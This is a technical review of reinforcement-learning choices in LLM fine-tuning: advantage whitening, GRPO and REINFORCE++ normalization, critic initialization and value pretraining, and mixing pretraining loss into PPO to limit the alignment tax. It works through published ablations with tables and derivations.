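The first row gives the average chat score from OpenAssistant's reward model, which Xu and colleagues did not use in training. The other rows give the percentage of problems that at least one sampled program solves, with five programs per problem for APPS and 10, 100 or 1,000 for CodeContest.

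| Test | SFT model | Baseline PPO | + whitening | + large batch | + moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat score | 0.532 | 0.706 | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0.718 |
| APPS, introductory | 38.6 | 18.0 | 38.1 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| APPS, interview | 10.1 | 2.4 | 11.4 | 14.6 | 18.0 |
| APPS, competition | 3.9 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| CodeContest, 10 programs | 0.9 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| CodeContest, 100 programs | 4.3 | 6.0 | 9.4 | 12.8 | 13.7 |
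| CodeContest, 1,000 programs | 12.0 | 7.7 | 15.4 | 19.6 | 21.4 |

On chat, PPO without whitening, the larger batch or the moving reference already raised the score by 0.174. Whitening added 0.010, the larger batch added nothing, and the moving reference added 0.002. Xu and colleagues report neither repeated seeds nor error bars for these runs, so even the 0.010 gain could be due to chance. Doubling the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the chat score from 0.718 to 0.629, a drop almost nine times as large as the gain from whitening. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the finished PPO model with the SFT model (58 wins, 29 ties and 13 losses on 100 prompts), but not to compare the variants in the ablation.

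Whitening made a much bigger difference on code. After baseline PPO, the model solved fewer than half as many introductory APPS problems as the SFT model. With whitening, it solved about as many of these as the SFT model and slightly more of the harder ones. With the other two changes added, it performed well above the SFT model.

In Xu and colleagues' table, whitening added 20.1 points on introductory APPS problems and the larger batch added 4.2. Whitening also added more on the two harder levels. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that the larger batch helped most, especially for code. Whitening may have added more because it came first, when the failing run had the most to gain. Xu and colleagues did not try the larger batch without whitening, which would have shown whether either change can replace the other.

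In a separate test with the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama, APPS results improved steadily with batch size. The learning rate may explain part of this. Xu and colleagues give a default batch size of 512 and a policy learning rate of $10^{-5}$, 20 times what Zheng and colleagues used. If the baseline had the same learning rate, its updates were just as large but based on an eighth of the data.

*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tests the relationship between learning rate and batch size for GRPO. When the learning rate grew with the square root of the batch size, models trained with batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts learned at about the same rate per sampled response. By that rule, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ at a batch size of 512 corresponds to about $3.5\times10^{-6}$ at 64. Lowering the learning rate might have made the baseline work without whitening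 or a larger batch.

The moving reference weakens the KL penalty because the policy can drift far from the SFT model if it drifts slowly. This is fairly safe when test cases supply the reward, since a program has to pass them. The KL penalty matters more in chat, where the policy can exploit its reward model, and the gain of 0.002 is negligible.

The contrast between chat and code is plausible if whitening mainly compensates for a poor critic. In the APPS runs, a program earned 10 points if it passed every test and 0 otherwise, a reward that is hard to predict from a half-written program. Xu and colleagues also normalized the critic's values, but didn't test this separately in their ablation.

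### Other evidence from chat training

Zheng and colleagues tested whitening and clipping advantages together. In the four-token example, a limit of 1 would turn −1.4 and 1.4 into −1 and 1, so "Paris" would count five times as much as the end marker instead of seven. A tight limit stabilized their 7-billion-parameter chat model for a fixed period, much as clipping the rewards did. But they found the advantage limit more sensitive and harder to tune, so they recommend constraining the rewards instead. Their description of PPO-max doesn't include advantage whitening. As with their reward tests, the evidence is training curves, not comparisons of the answers.

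*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* shows that chat training can work without advantage whitening, at least under a different loss. Its algorithm, KLQ, trains the policy and critic together through one squared-error loss, with no advantages to whiten. With 1-billion-parameter Pythia policies, KLQ reached about the same reward as TRL's PPO on Reddit summaries and single-turn dialogue, and a language-model judge preferred its answers. But KLQ differs from PPO in too many ways to show how removing whitening would affect PPO.

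### Statistics for each prompt

Most later tests of normalization use GRPO or similar methods without a critic. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that this division introduces a bias, because each prompt gets its own divisor.

For rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the divisor is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers. Prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves have a small divisor and get more weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out the effect for large groups. GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, so a small improvement on a prompt has the weight

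$$w(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

This is 2 for a prompt the model solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves 1 percent of the time. Both objectives are highest when the model solves every prompt, but they weight prompts differently during training.

With a chat reward model, the same division can amplify meaningless score differences. Four answers with scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as answers with scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5. PPO's usual whitening does not do this, because all prompts in a batch share one divisor. Liu, Chen and colleagues make the same distinction, so their criticism is not a reason to turn off whitening in PPO.

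The correction, Dr. GRPO, was tested only on maths. It removes both the division by the standard deviation and the division by response length. With both removed, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote much shorter wrong answers while its reward still rose. Because both changes were made at once, the test doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, instead keep the division but compute the statistics over the whole batch. They show that an answer with an extreme reward increases its own group's standard deviation, which shrinks its advantage. For independent, normally distributed rewards with variance $\sigma^2$ and a group of $N$ answers, the expected squared divisor, given that one reward lies $e$ above the true mean, is

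$$\frac{(N-1)^2}{N^2}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{N-1}{N^2}\,e^2.$$

With four answers and $\sigma = 1$, this is 0.56 if $e = 0$ and 2.25 if $e = 3$, so the divisor, which is the square root, roughly doubles. With 1,024 answers, the divisor changes by less than half a percent. The proof assumes that all rewards have the same mean, which holds for answers to one prompt but not for a batch that mixes easy and hard prompts. Subtracting the mean of the whole batch gives every answer to an easy prompt a high advantage. In PPO the critic corrects for this, but REINFORCE++ has no critic.

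*Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) reports that the difficulty of the search queries dominated the batch-normalized advantages, and that the model learned almost nothing. Subtracting each query's own mean, without dividing by a standard deviation, worked best.

For chat, Hu, Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts, with a reward model trained on about 700,000 comparisons. Their other tests use maths and logic problems with checkable answers:

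| Test | GRPO, group statistics | REINFORCE++, batch statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult chat prompts (Arena-Hard) | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| 30 competition problems used for training | 95.0 | 71.0 |
| New competition problems, one attempt | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| New competition problems, 16 attempts | 0.4 | 40.0 |
| Logic puzzles, average | 55.7 | 62.1 |

REINFORCE++ and GRPO tied on chat. REINFORCE++ sampled one answer per prompt instead of four, and its answers were about 3 percent shorter. The large differences come from training on only 30 problems, which GRPO had almost memorized. Comparing the methods at equal training accuracy would better show whether the statistics caused the failure on new problems.

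Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, also favor dividing by the batch's standard deviation. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on maths. On easy problems, nearly all answers soon got the same reward, so the standard deviation became tiny and dividing by it made training unstable. On hard problems, the division made little difference. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than using the group for both. *REINFORCE++* cites this result as third-party validation, but Jian Hu, its lead author, also co-wrote *Tricks or Traps*.

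Other groups found smaller differences. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), normalizing advantages with batch statistics was only marginally better than using group statistics or skipping the division. *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning model, found no significant difference between minibatch statistics, group statistics and no normalization. But in *TRiMS* (2026), which trains models to shorten their reasoning, training with group statistics collapsed near step 280. Advantages reached 3.75 in that setup, twice the maximum with batch statistics.

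*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) removes batch whitening from PPO with a critic on maths problems, and reports similar training reward and better accuracy on new competition problems. This points the opposite way from Xu and colleagues' results on code. Its explanation is that advantages should shrink as the policy approaches the best it can do, but whitening scales them back up. If the advantages' standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.05, whitening turns an error of 0.02 into 0.4 instead of 0.04.

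The two results may come from different stages of training. Xu and colleagues' baseline was failing, while the maths policy had almost mastered its training problems. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* still turns whitening on in its maths example.

A chat policy is less likely to reach the point where nearly all advantages are close to zero, because a reward model gives different scores even to good answers. We therefore can't assume that either the benefit on code or the harm on maths carries over to chat. None of these studies tested the two steps of whitening separately on a chat task, but OpenRLHF's option to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would make this easy.

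## Should the critic start from the reward model?

Whitening is most useful when the critic is inaccurate, and early in training the critic's accuracy depends mostly on its starting weights. The codebases offer three ways to build it:

- a new output layer, called a value head, on the policy's own network, as in TRL's old trainer;
- a separate network that starts as a copy of the SFT model, with a new value head;
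- a separate network that starts as a copy of the reward model, including the layer that produces the score.

A developer can add a warm-up to any of them, meaning a period at the start when only the critic trains. If the policy and the critic share a network, the warm-up can train only the value head, because changing the shared layers would change the policy too.

Both separate critics derive from the SFT model, since OpenAI's reward model also began as a copy of it. The dispute is about whether the reward model's extra training on human comparisons makes it a better or worse starting point for the critic.

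### What each critic costs in memory

A model that trains with Adam in mixed precision needs about 16 bytes per parameter, for its weights, gradients, a 32-bit copy of the weights and Adam's two running averages. A frozen 16-bit model needs 2. For a policy with 13 billion parameters and a reference model of the same size, this gives:

| Critic | Reward model | Memory for the critic | Memory for all models |
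|---|---|---|---|
| Value head on the policy | 350 million | almost none | 235 GB |
| Separate, from the SFT model | 350 million | 208 GB | 443 GB |
| Separate, from the reward model | 350 million | 6 GB | 240 GB |
| Separate, from the reward model | 13 billion | 208 GB | 468 GB |

The totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that a network stores for computing gradients.

A critic copied from the reward model is also the same size as the reward model. The third row shows the pairing in DeepSpeed-Chat's first example, where the policy has about 37 times as many parameters as the critic. A critic this small saves nearly as much memory as sharing one network would, and its updates don't disturb the policy. It might be good enough, since it has to predict the score of a reward model no larger than itself. But it also has to predict what a much larger policy will write next, and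 Yao and colleagues do not compare critics of different sizes.

The critic must predict a value for each of the policy's tokens, so it needs the policy's tokenizer. A reward model from another model family can retokenize finished text and score it, but it can't easily become the critic.

Developers can also reduce the hardware needed by having models share GPUs. NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by RLHF*, a guide to NeMo-Aligner, recommends running the critic and the reward model in one job and keeping whichever is idle in CPU memory. In the newer NeMo RL, the policy, the critic and the text generator run in turn on the same GPUs.

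A warm-up takes extra time instead of extra memory. NeMo RL still samples and scores responses during it and skips only the policy's updates, so a warm-up step takes almost as long as a normal one. Warm-up is off by default, and NVIDIA gives ten steps as an example.

### The case for the reward model

NVIDIA advises starting the critic from the reward model so that the critic gives useful feedback early in training, when a random value head would mostly add noise. A reward model has already learned which finished answers people prefer.

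Huang and colleagues make the stronger claim that starting the critic from the reward model can greatly improve the policy's first gradients and reduce both drift and the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities during alignment training. They cite a 2023 paper by Noukhovitch, one of their co-authors, but its main experiments test periodically resetting the policy to a moving average of its own weights. Those resets reduced drift, but this is little evidence about the critic's starting weights. Huang and colleagues' own ablation tested reward whitening.

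The head start also requires the critic's output to be on the same scale as the rewards. A fixed offset stored in the reward model's last layer causes no mismatch, because the critic inherits it. With running normalization, the code has to normalize the critic's output in the same way as the rewards, or training must first correct the difference. For example, the scores of Huang and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter reward model averaged 4.8 on the validation data. If the code normalizes an average score to 0 but leaves the critic's output alone, the critic starts by predicting about 4.8 where it should predict 0.

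### A reward model's output before the last token

The main argument against starting the critic from the reward model is that the two have different tasks. The critic must estimate value at every token, but the reward model's loss uses only its output at the end marker. Training provides no targets for the reward model's outputs at earlier tokens.

Huang and colleagues print a 1-billion-parameter reward model's output at each token of one summary. It is −4.87 at the first token, stays strongly negative for most of the text, and reaches 0.65 at the end marker. They found the same pattern for all their policies and reward models, with outputs before the end marker almost always negative.

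Running these numbers through GAE shows what PPO would do with them in its first update. The critic's prediction before a token is its output at the previous token. The policy still equals the reference model, so all KL terms are zero and the only reward is the final 0.65. The printed example skips some tokens in the middle, so the table treats "leave" as if it came directly after "5". The last column shows a critic that predicts zero everywhere, like the one in OpenAI's 2019 code.

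| Token | Critic's prediction | TD error | Advantage, $\lambda=0.95$ | Advantage, $\lambda=1$ | Zero critic, $\lambda=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| en | −4.87 | 0.40 | 3.60 | 5.52 | 0.41 |
| with | −4.47 | −1.38 | 3.37 | 5.12 | 0.43 |
| GF | −5.85 | 0.86 | 5.00 | 6.50 | 0.45 |
| for | −4.99 | −2.05 | 4.36 | 5.64 | 0.48 |
| 5 | −7.04 | 0.47 | 6.75 | 7.69 | 0.50 |
| leave | −6.57 | 1.94 | 6.61 | 7.22 | 0.53 |
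| me | −4.63 | 0.70 | 4.91 | 5.28 | 0.56 |
| alone | −3.93 | 2.10 | 4.44 | 4.58 | 0.59 |
| ? | −1.83 | 2.07 | 2.46 | 2.48 | 0.62 |
| end marker | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.65 |

The summary got an unremarkable score, but nearly every token has a large positive advantage. On the validation data, scores from a reward model of this size had a standard deviation of about 1.7, so for most tokens the error is larger than the typical difference in score between two answers.

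In the $\lambda = 1$ column, each advantage is the score minus the critic's prediction, so the missing tokens affect only the row for "leave", where the critic's true prediction is its output at a skipped token. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the missing tokens would also change the five rows above it. If the gap were 30 tokens long, everything after the gap would count about a fifth as much toward the advantages of the tokens before it.

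The errors are larger at $\lambda = 1$ but do less harm. The critic predicts the value before the policy picks the token, so the error adds noise but doesn't bias the update toward any token. It averages out over many samples, like the constant in advantage whitening.

At $\lambda = 0.95$ the advantage also includes the critic's later predictions, and those depend on what the policy writes. Suppose the policy can either end its answer now or write a word followed by 20 more tokens, and the score is 0.65 in both cases. The critic predicts −5 at every point before the end. If the policy stops, GAE estimates the outcome as 0.65. If it continues, the estimate is

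$$-5\,(1 - 0.95^{20}) + 0.65 \times 0.95^{20} \approx -2.97.$$

Stopping looks 3.6 points better than continuing, even though the answers are equally good. With a critic that predicts zero, continuing would get 0.23, so the gap would be only 0.4 points. Whitening the advantages can't fix this, because it shifts both options by the same amount.

The critic corrects these errors as it trains. Huang and colleagues' PPO runs had almost 2,000 batches of 512 responses, so a critic that needs a few dozen batches to adjust is wrong for only a small part of the run. But the policy may learn something harmful in the meantime and not recover.

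### The comparison on a chat model

Zheng and colleagues tested the critic's starting weights on their 7-billion-parameter chat model. They call the reward model a "less-than-perfect choice" because it scores whole responses, while the critic must judge each step. Using their PPO-max recipe, they compared a critic that started from the reward model with one that started from the SFT model and had a random value head. They also tried training the critic alone until its loss was close to zero before starting PPO.

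Starting the critic from the reward model and starting it from the SFT model led to similar final results. The choice affected only numerical stability early in training, which suggests that PPO can train either network into a working critic. Training the critic before the policy made the whole run steadier. Zheng and colleagues recommend this instead of the usual learning-rate warm-up, a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start. PPO-max starts the critic from the reward model and also trains it alone for a period.

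This is the most relevant evidence for chat, but like the paper's other tests, it consists of training curves, so a small difference in quality could have gone unnoticed. A large effect on training would probably have shown in the curves, as it did when the *policy* started from a model without supervised fine-tuning and lost much of its language ability.

### Long reasoning, where the start matters

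The strongest evidence against starting the critic from the reward model without preparing it first comes from maths problems. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 32B to solve problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer. A rule-based checker scores only the answer, giving 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong.

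With standard PPO, the responses quickly became much shorter and accuracy fell. The checker ignores the reasoning and doesn't reward short responses, so Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause by plotting the advantages by position. They found larger positive errors at earlier tokens. The critic had started from a reward model, and its predictions were lowest at the beginning of the response, as in the Reddit summary. According to them, the values are low there because a response looks less complete the earlier it is cut off.

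Their method, VC-PPO, makes two changes. The first is value pretraining, a long warm-up that trains only the critic. A fixed policy, such as the SFT model, generates responses, and the critic learns to predict their actual total rewards ($\lambda = 1$). Yuan and colleagues save the critic and reuse it in later runs. After this pretraining, the responses no longer collapsed.

The critic's loss fell in two phases. It dropped quickly at first, which Yuan and colleagues interpret as the critic finding the right range of values. Then it fell slowly, as the critic learned which tokens lead to good answers. A very short warm-up might cover only the first phase. They compared three lengths of pretraining, each followed by 100 steps of PPO:

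| Test | 50 critic-only steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one attempt | 20.6 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| AIME, 32 attempts | 56.7 | 63.3 | 63.6 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 43.9 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
| Programming (Codeforces) | 7.7 | 8.6 | 8.9 |

They recommend 100 steps and suggest that the critic overfits after that. Only the AIME score for one attempt supports this, since the other scores are about the same or slightly better at 150 steps than at 100. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the drop from 30.1 to 25.1 could easily be noise. The improvement from 50 to 100 steps is more convincing because it shows up on every test.

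The second change is to use separate values of $\lambda$ for the critic's targets and the policy's advantages. VC-PPO trains the critic with $\lambda = 1$ because the final reward barely reaches the early tokens of a long response at $\lambda = 0.95$. It uses a lower value for the policy to reduce noise in the policy's updates.

Yuan and colleagues also give a derivation meant to show that this separation adds no bias to the policy's gradient. The derivation correctly removes the critic's prediction before each token, which cancels out on average. But when the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1, the later predictions remain in the estimate, so an inaccurate critic can still push the policy in the wrong direction.

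With responses limited to 8,000 tokens, the results were:

| Test | Standard PPO | VC-PPO without separate $\lambda$ values | VC-PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one attempt | 5.6 | 29.4 | 41.9 | 35.8 |
| AIME, 32 attempts | 36.7 | 66.7 | 76.6 | 63.0 |
| GPQA | 38.7 | 46.9 | 48.6 | not reported |
| Codeforces | 7.3 | 9.9 | 11.4 | not reported |

The 24-point gap between standard PPO and VC-PPO without separate $\lambda$ values may not be due to value pretraining alone. The version without separate values has the same AIME and GPQA scores as another run in the paper, which used $\lambda = 1$ for both the critic and the policy. If they are the same run, the gap reflects both pretraining and a change in $\lambda$.

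In that other experiment, the critic's $\lambda$ stayed at 1 and only the policy's changed. AIME scores were 34.3 with a policy $\lambda$ of 0.9, 41.3 with 0.95, 41.9 with 0.99 and 29.4 with 1. So the policy needs some of the noise reduction that GAE provides, but the choice of $\lambda$ matters little between 0.95 and 0.99.

A month later, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, published a cleaner ablation. They made seven changes to PPO, including both changes from VC-PPO, then removed one at a time. They again used Qwen2.5 32B, this time without any supervised fine-tuning, and averaged the score over 32 attempts at AIME 2024:

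| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate $\lambda$ values | 33 |
| VAPO without adjusting the policy's $\lambda$ to response length | 45 |
| VAPO without one of the other four changes | 46 to 55 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

Value pretraining mattered most. Without it, the model collapsed just as it did with standard PPO, even with the other six changes in place. Three runs of the full method all peaked at 60 or 61, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 49-point drop from removing value pretraining or the 27-point drop from using the same $\lambda$ for both models. However, the two papers are not independent, because they come from the same ByteDance team and use the same base model.

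The two papers also don't show that the reward model is a worse start than the SFT model, because neither reports a critic that started from the SFT model. In both, the critic that failed came from a reward model, and the remedy was to train it before the policy. A critic that started from the SFT model might have avoided the collapse without pretraining, or it might have needed just as much.

### How far this applies to chat

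The collapse in these papers had several causes that are weaker or absent in chat training. Yuan and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, because a policy can't exploit a rule-based checker the way it can exploit a reward model. A chat policy that suddenly began ending its answers early would normally incur a KL penalty. Short answers can also be good in chat, whereas solving the maths problems requires long reasoning.

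The reward model is also a better match for the critic in chat than in maths. In the maths experiments, a checker supplied the rewards, so the critic started from a model trained to predict something else. In chat, the same reward model usually supplies both the score and the critic's starting weights. That is why the critic in the Reddit example was already close just before the end, predicting 0.24 for a score of 0.65.

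Experiments with shorter responses are also fairly reassuring. Huang and colleagues started the critic from the reward model and used $\lambda = 0.95$ for both models on summaries of at most 53 tokens. GPT-3.5 judged the summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter policy better than the human-written ones almost 80 percent of the time. Zheng and colleagues also started the critic from the reward model when they ran plain PPO. The critic's error should have made responses shorter, but they became longer, probably because the reward model's bias toward long answers had a stronger effect.

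The argument for separate $\lambda$ values may carry over better to chat, because chat answers can be long. DeepSpeed-Chat's benchmark uses answers of 256 tokens. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the last TD error has a weight of about 7 percent at the first token of a 53-token summary, but about two millionths at the first token of a 256-token answer. Setting the critic's $\lambda$ to 1 requires no extra model and hardly any computation, so it would be easy to test on chat.

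VAPO's rule for the policy's $\lambda$ needs more care. It sets

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

for a response of $l$ tokens. This gives 0.9975 for 8,000 tokens and 0.92 for 256, but only 0.62 for 53 and exactly zero for 20. Below 20 tokens it is negative, which makes no sense in GAE. NeMo RL offers this rule as an option, with the same constant of 0.05 in NVIDIA's example, so anyone who uses it for chat should change the constant or set a lower limit.

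For ordinary chat training, whether the critic starts from the reward model or the SFT model seems to matter little, as long as the critic is a separate network. The reward model's size may be a better reason to choose between them. A critic-only warm-up has more support, from Zheng and colleagues' curves and from the maths results, but 50 or 100 steps may be more than chat needs. *VAPO* samples 8,192 responses per round. Its 50 warm-up steps use about 410,000 responses if they are sampling rounds, which is more than InstructGPT's entire PPO run, or 25,600 if they are gradient steps on 512 responses each.

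Instead of copying a number of steps, a developer can check whether the critic is ready. NeMo RL reports the critic's explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(\hat G - V)}{\text{Var}(\hat G)},$$

where $\hat G$ is the critic's target and $V$ its prediction. A value near 1 means that the predictions follow the targets closely. However, this measure ignores constant errors. A critic whose predictions are all exactly 5 points too low would still score a perfect 1, and a critic copied from a reward model is likely to start with an error of this kind. The developer should therefore also compare the average prediction with the average target, both of which NeMo RL logs.

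## Is pretraining loss needed?

A reward model scores answers only to the prompts used in PPO, so other abilities can decline without lowering the reward. This happened with OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which followed instructions better than GPT-3 after PPO but did worse on several public language benchmarks. OpenAI wanted to keep this decline, called an alignment tax, small because a large one gives people a reason to prefer the unaligned model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the general problem as over-optimization, in which a model learns too much from one reward and gets worse outside its training distribution.

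OpenAI's solution was to keep training the policy on pretraining text during PPO. The PPO-ptx objective, which training maximizes, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R - \beta K\big] + c_{\text{ptx}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

The first part is the usual reward with its KL penalty, where $K$ is the log-ratio between the policy and the SFT model, added up over the whole response. The second part increases when the policy gives a higher probability to $z$, a text from GPT-3's pretraining data. The coefficient $c_{\text{ptx}}$ sets the weight of this second part, and OpenAI used 27.8. For each minibatch, OpenAI's code multiplies the pretraining gradient by this coefficient and adds it to the PPO gradient.

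### OpenAI's experiment

OpenAI trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters with and without the mix, and used human ratings to choose learning rates for both versions. Even the policies without the mix had been trained on some pretraining text, which made up 10 percent of the data in the supervised training just before PPO.

The table gives the 175-billion-parameter results from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, with a few solved examples in each prompt:

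| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO with the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading and reasoning (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC, questions in a conversation (F1) | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (accuracy) | 79.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

The mix recovered all of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. On QuAC and HellaSwag, the policy with the mix beat GPT-3. The mix recovered less when the prompt contained no solved examples. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5 and the policy with the mix scored 15.2. But a model with supervised fine-tuning and no PPO scored 15.8, so PPO was probably not the main cause of that drop.

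OpenAI chose the coefficient by testing a range of values on the 1.3-billion-parameter policy. Values of 20 or more reversed the declines on SQuADv2 and DROP, but larger values also lowered the reward. A value of 27.8 worked well for all three model sizes. Because OpenAI used SQuADv2 and DROP for this search, the gains on translation and HellaSwag are better evidence that the mix protects abilities in general.

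The team also tried a larger KL penalty instead of the mix. They raised $\beta$ as high as 2.0, 100 times its usual value, and used GPT-3 as the reference model. The reward dropped sharply, and SQuADv2 and DROP scores still did not fully recover. A likely reason is that the KL penalty compares the two models only on answers to the PPO prompts. If few of those prompts ask for a translation, the penalty does little to preserve the model's ability to translate. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of situations.

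Human labelers rated the answers about equally with and without the mix, and the coefficient hardly affected their ratings. On prompts that customers had sent to the older GPT-3 models, the larger policies did slightly worse with the mix. The experiment therefore supports using the mix to preserve other abilities, but not to improve chat answers.

The mix also reduced PPO's gains on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt a model to repeat common myths. The table shows the percentage of answers that were both truthful and informative, using the standard question-and-answer prompt:

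| Parameters | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO with the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 19.3 | 52.4 | 28.5 |
| 6 billion | 18.6 | 57.4 | 46.4 |
| 175 billion | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

Mixing in pretraining text removed almost three quarters of PPO's improvement in the smallest model, but only about an eighth in the largest. Perhaps the text brought back some of the myths, though OpenAI did not test this.

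The pretraining loss also doubled OpenAI's training time, because OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every response the policy wrote. With only four, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training. Preliminary runs with 32 got better human ratings but took several times as long.

Even with the pretraining mix, the benchmark regressions slowly returned when training ran longer. When OpenAI trained the smallest policy on 512,000 responses instead of 256,000, its SQuADv2 and DROP scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

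Mixing in the pretraining loss made PPO less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, every run with the 1.3- and 6-billion-parameter policies diverged at learning rates above $8.05\times10^{-6}$. The typical DeepSpeed-Chat command sets a higher rate, although the limit may well differ for other models and batch sizes.

### Why 27.8 does not transfer between codebases

The code multiplies the pretraining gradient by the coefficient and adds the result to the PPO gradient, so the coefficient's effect depends on the size of both gradients. In an invented example, the response has 100 tokens and the pretraining text has 1,000, and averaging over tokens gives a PPO gradient of size 0.5 and a pretraining gradient of size 0.02.

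| How the code combines the losses | PPO part | Pretraining part | Pretraining relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over tokens, coefficient 27.8 | 0.5 | 0.556 | 1.1 |
| Sums over tokens, coefficient 27.8 | 50 | 556 | 11 |
| Averages over tokens, coefficient 27.8, advantages one fifth as large | 0.1 | 0.556 | 5.6 |
| Averages over tokens, blends with weights 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.36 |

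Summing over tokens makes the pretraining mix ten times as strong here because the pretraining text is ten times as long as the response. If the code also sums over examples, the mix is stronger by another factor of eight, because OpenAI uses eight pretraining texts per response.

The third row shows what can happen when a developer turns off advantage whitening and the raw advantages have a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1. The InstructGPT paper doesn't state whether OpenAI whitened the advantages, so a developer who copies 27.8 can't know which advantage scale it was meant for.

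The code in the last row multiplies the pretraining loss by $w$ and the PPO loss by $1-w$. The ratio of the two weights is $w/(1-w)$, so $w = 0.9$ is equivalent to adding the pretraining loss to the PPO loss with a coefficient of 9. To match a coefficient of 27.8, $w$ would have to be $27.8/28.8$, or about 0.965. Setting $w$ to 27.8 would give the PPO loss a weight of −26.8, and the policy would learn to lower its reward.

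OpenRLHF's advice to tune the pretraining loss coefficient relative to the size of the policy loss can mislead. Whitened advantages average zero, so at the first step on each batch the policy loss is zero or close to it, even though its gradient can be large. Comparing the sizes of the two losses' gradients is safer.

### Pretraining text and supervised answers

A developer can also add a next-token loss on the SFT data, but this can work against the reward. Suppose the SFT data answers the question about the capital of France with "It is Paris", and PPO has taught the policy to write a fuller answer with a higher score. Replaying the SFT example pulls the policy back toward the old answer. Pretraining text, such as an encyclopedia article about Paris, interferes less because it doesn't prescribe an answer to that question. It also helps preserve abilities that the SFT data doesn't cover.

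An option's name may not make clear which kind of text it needs. OpenDILab describes `ptx_coef` in its PPO trainer, which is not one of the five codebases, as the weight of a "supervised loss from pre-trained data". A user could take this to mean either pretraining text or instruction data, and pass in the latter. A third-party extension of DeepSpeed-Chat, listed on Ecosyste.ms, has a separate feature for each loss. Anyone comparing results should therefore check the dataset as well as the coefficient.

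### Tests on open models

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin et al., 2023) compares several ways to reduce the tax. It uses OpenLLaMA-3B, partly because that model's pretraining data is public. Most of its tests use rejection sampling instead of PPO. In each round, the model writes 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and then trains on the highest-scoring answer to each.

"Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF" measured how RLHF affected a model's performance on commonsense questions, reading comprehension and French to English translation. Reading comprehension and translation got worse throughout training, while commonsense scores rose at first and then fell. Stopping early reduced the alignment tax, which is the loss of abilities learned in pretraining, but also led to a lower reward.

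To test replay, Lin and colleagues added up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data, or about 1.6 billion tokens. They compared this with model averaging, which combines the weights from before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{RLHF}}.$$

The averaged model is the SFT model at $\alpha = 0$ and the model after RLHF at $\alpha = 1$. Replay gave a better trade-off between reward and reading comprehension than averaging did, but averaging was better for commonsense questions and translation.

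Lin and colleagues suspect that replay fell short because it covered so little of the pretraining data. They put the share at about 0.03 percent, but 1.6 billion of 1.2 trillion tokens is 0.13 percent. Either way, the replayed text may have contained hardly any examples of some abilities.

Averaging also needs no pretraining data, and a developer can try many values of $\alpha$ after a single training run, whereas each new pretraining coefficient needs its own run. The moving average of the policy's weights in DeepSpeed-Chat and OpenRLHF is different because it mostly combines recent versions of the policy. At OpenAI's decay rate of 0.992, the starting weights make up less than 2 percent of that average after 500 updates.

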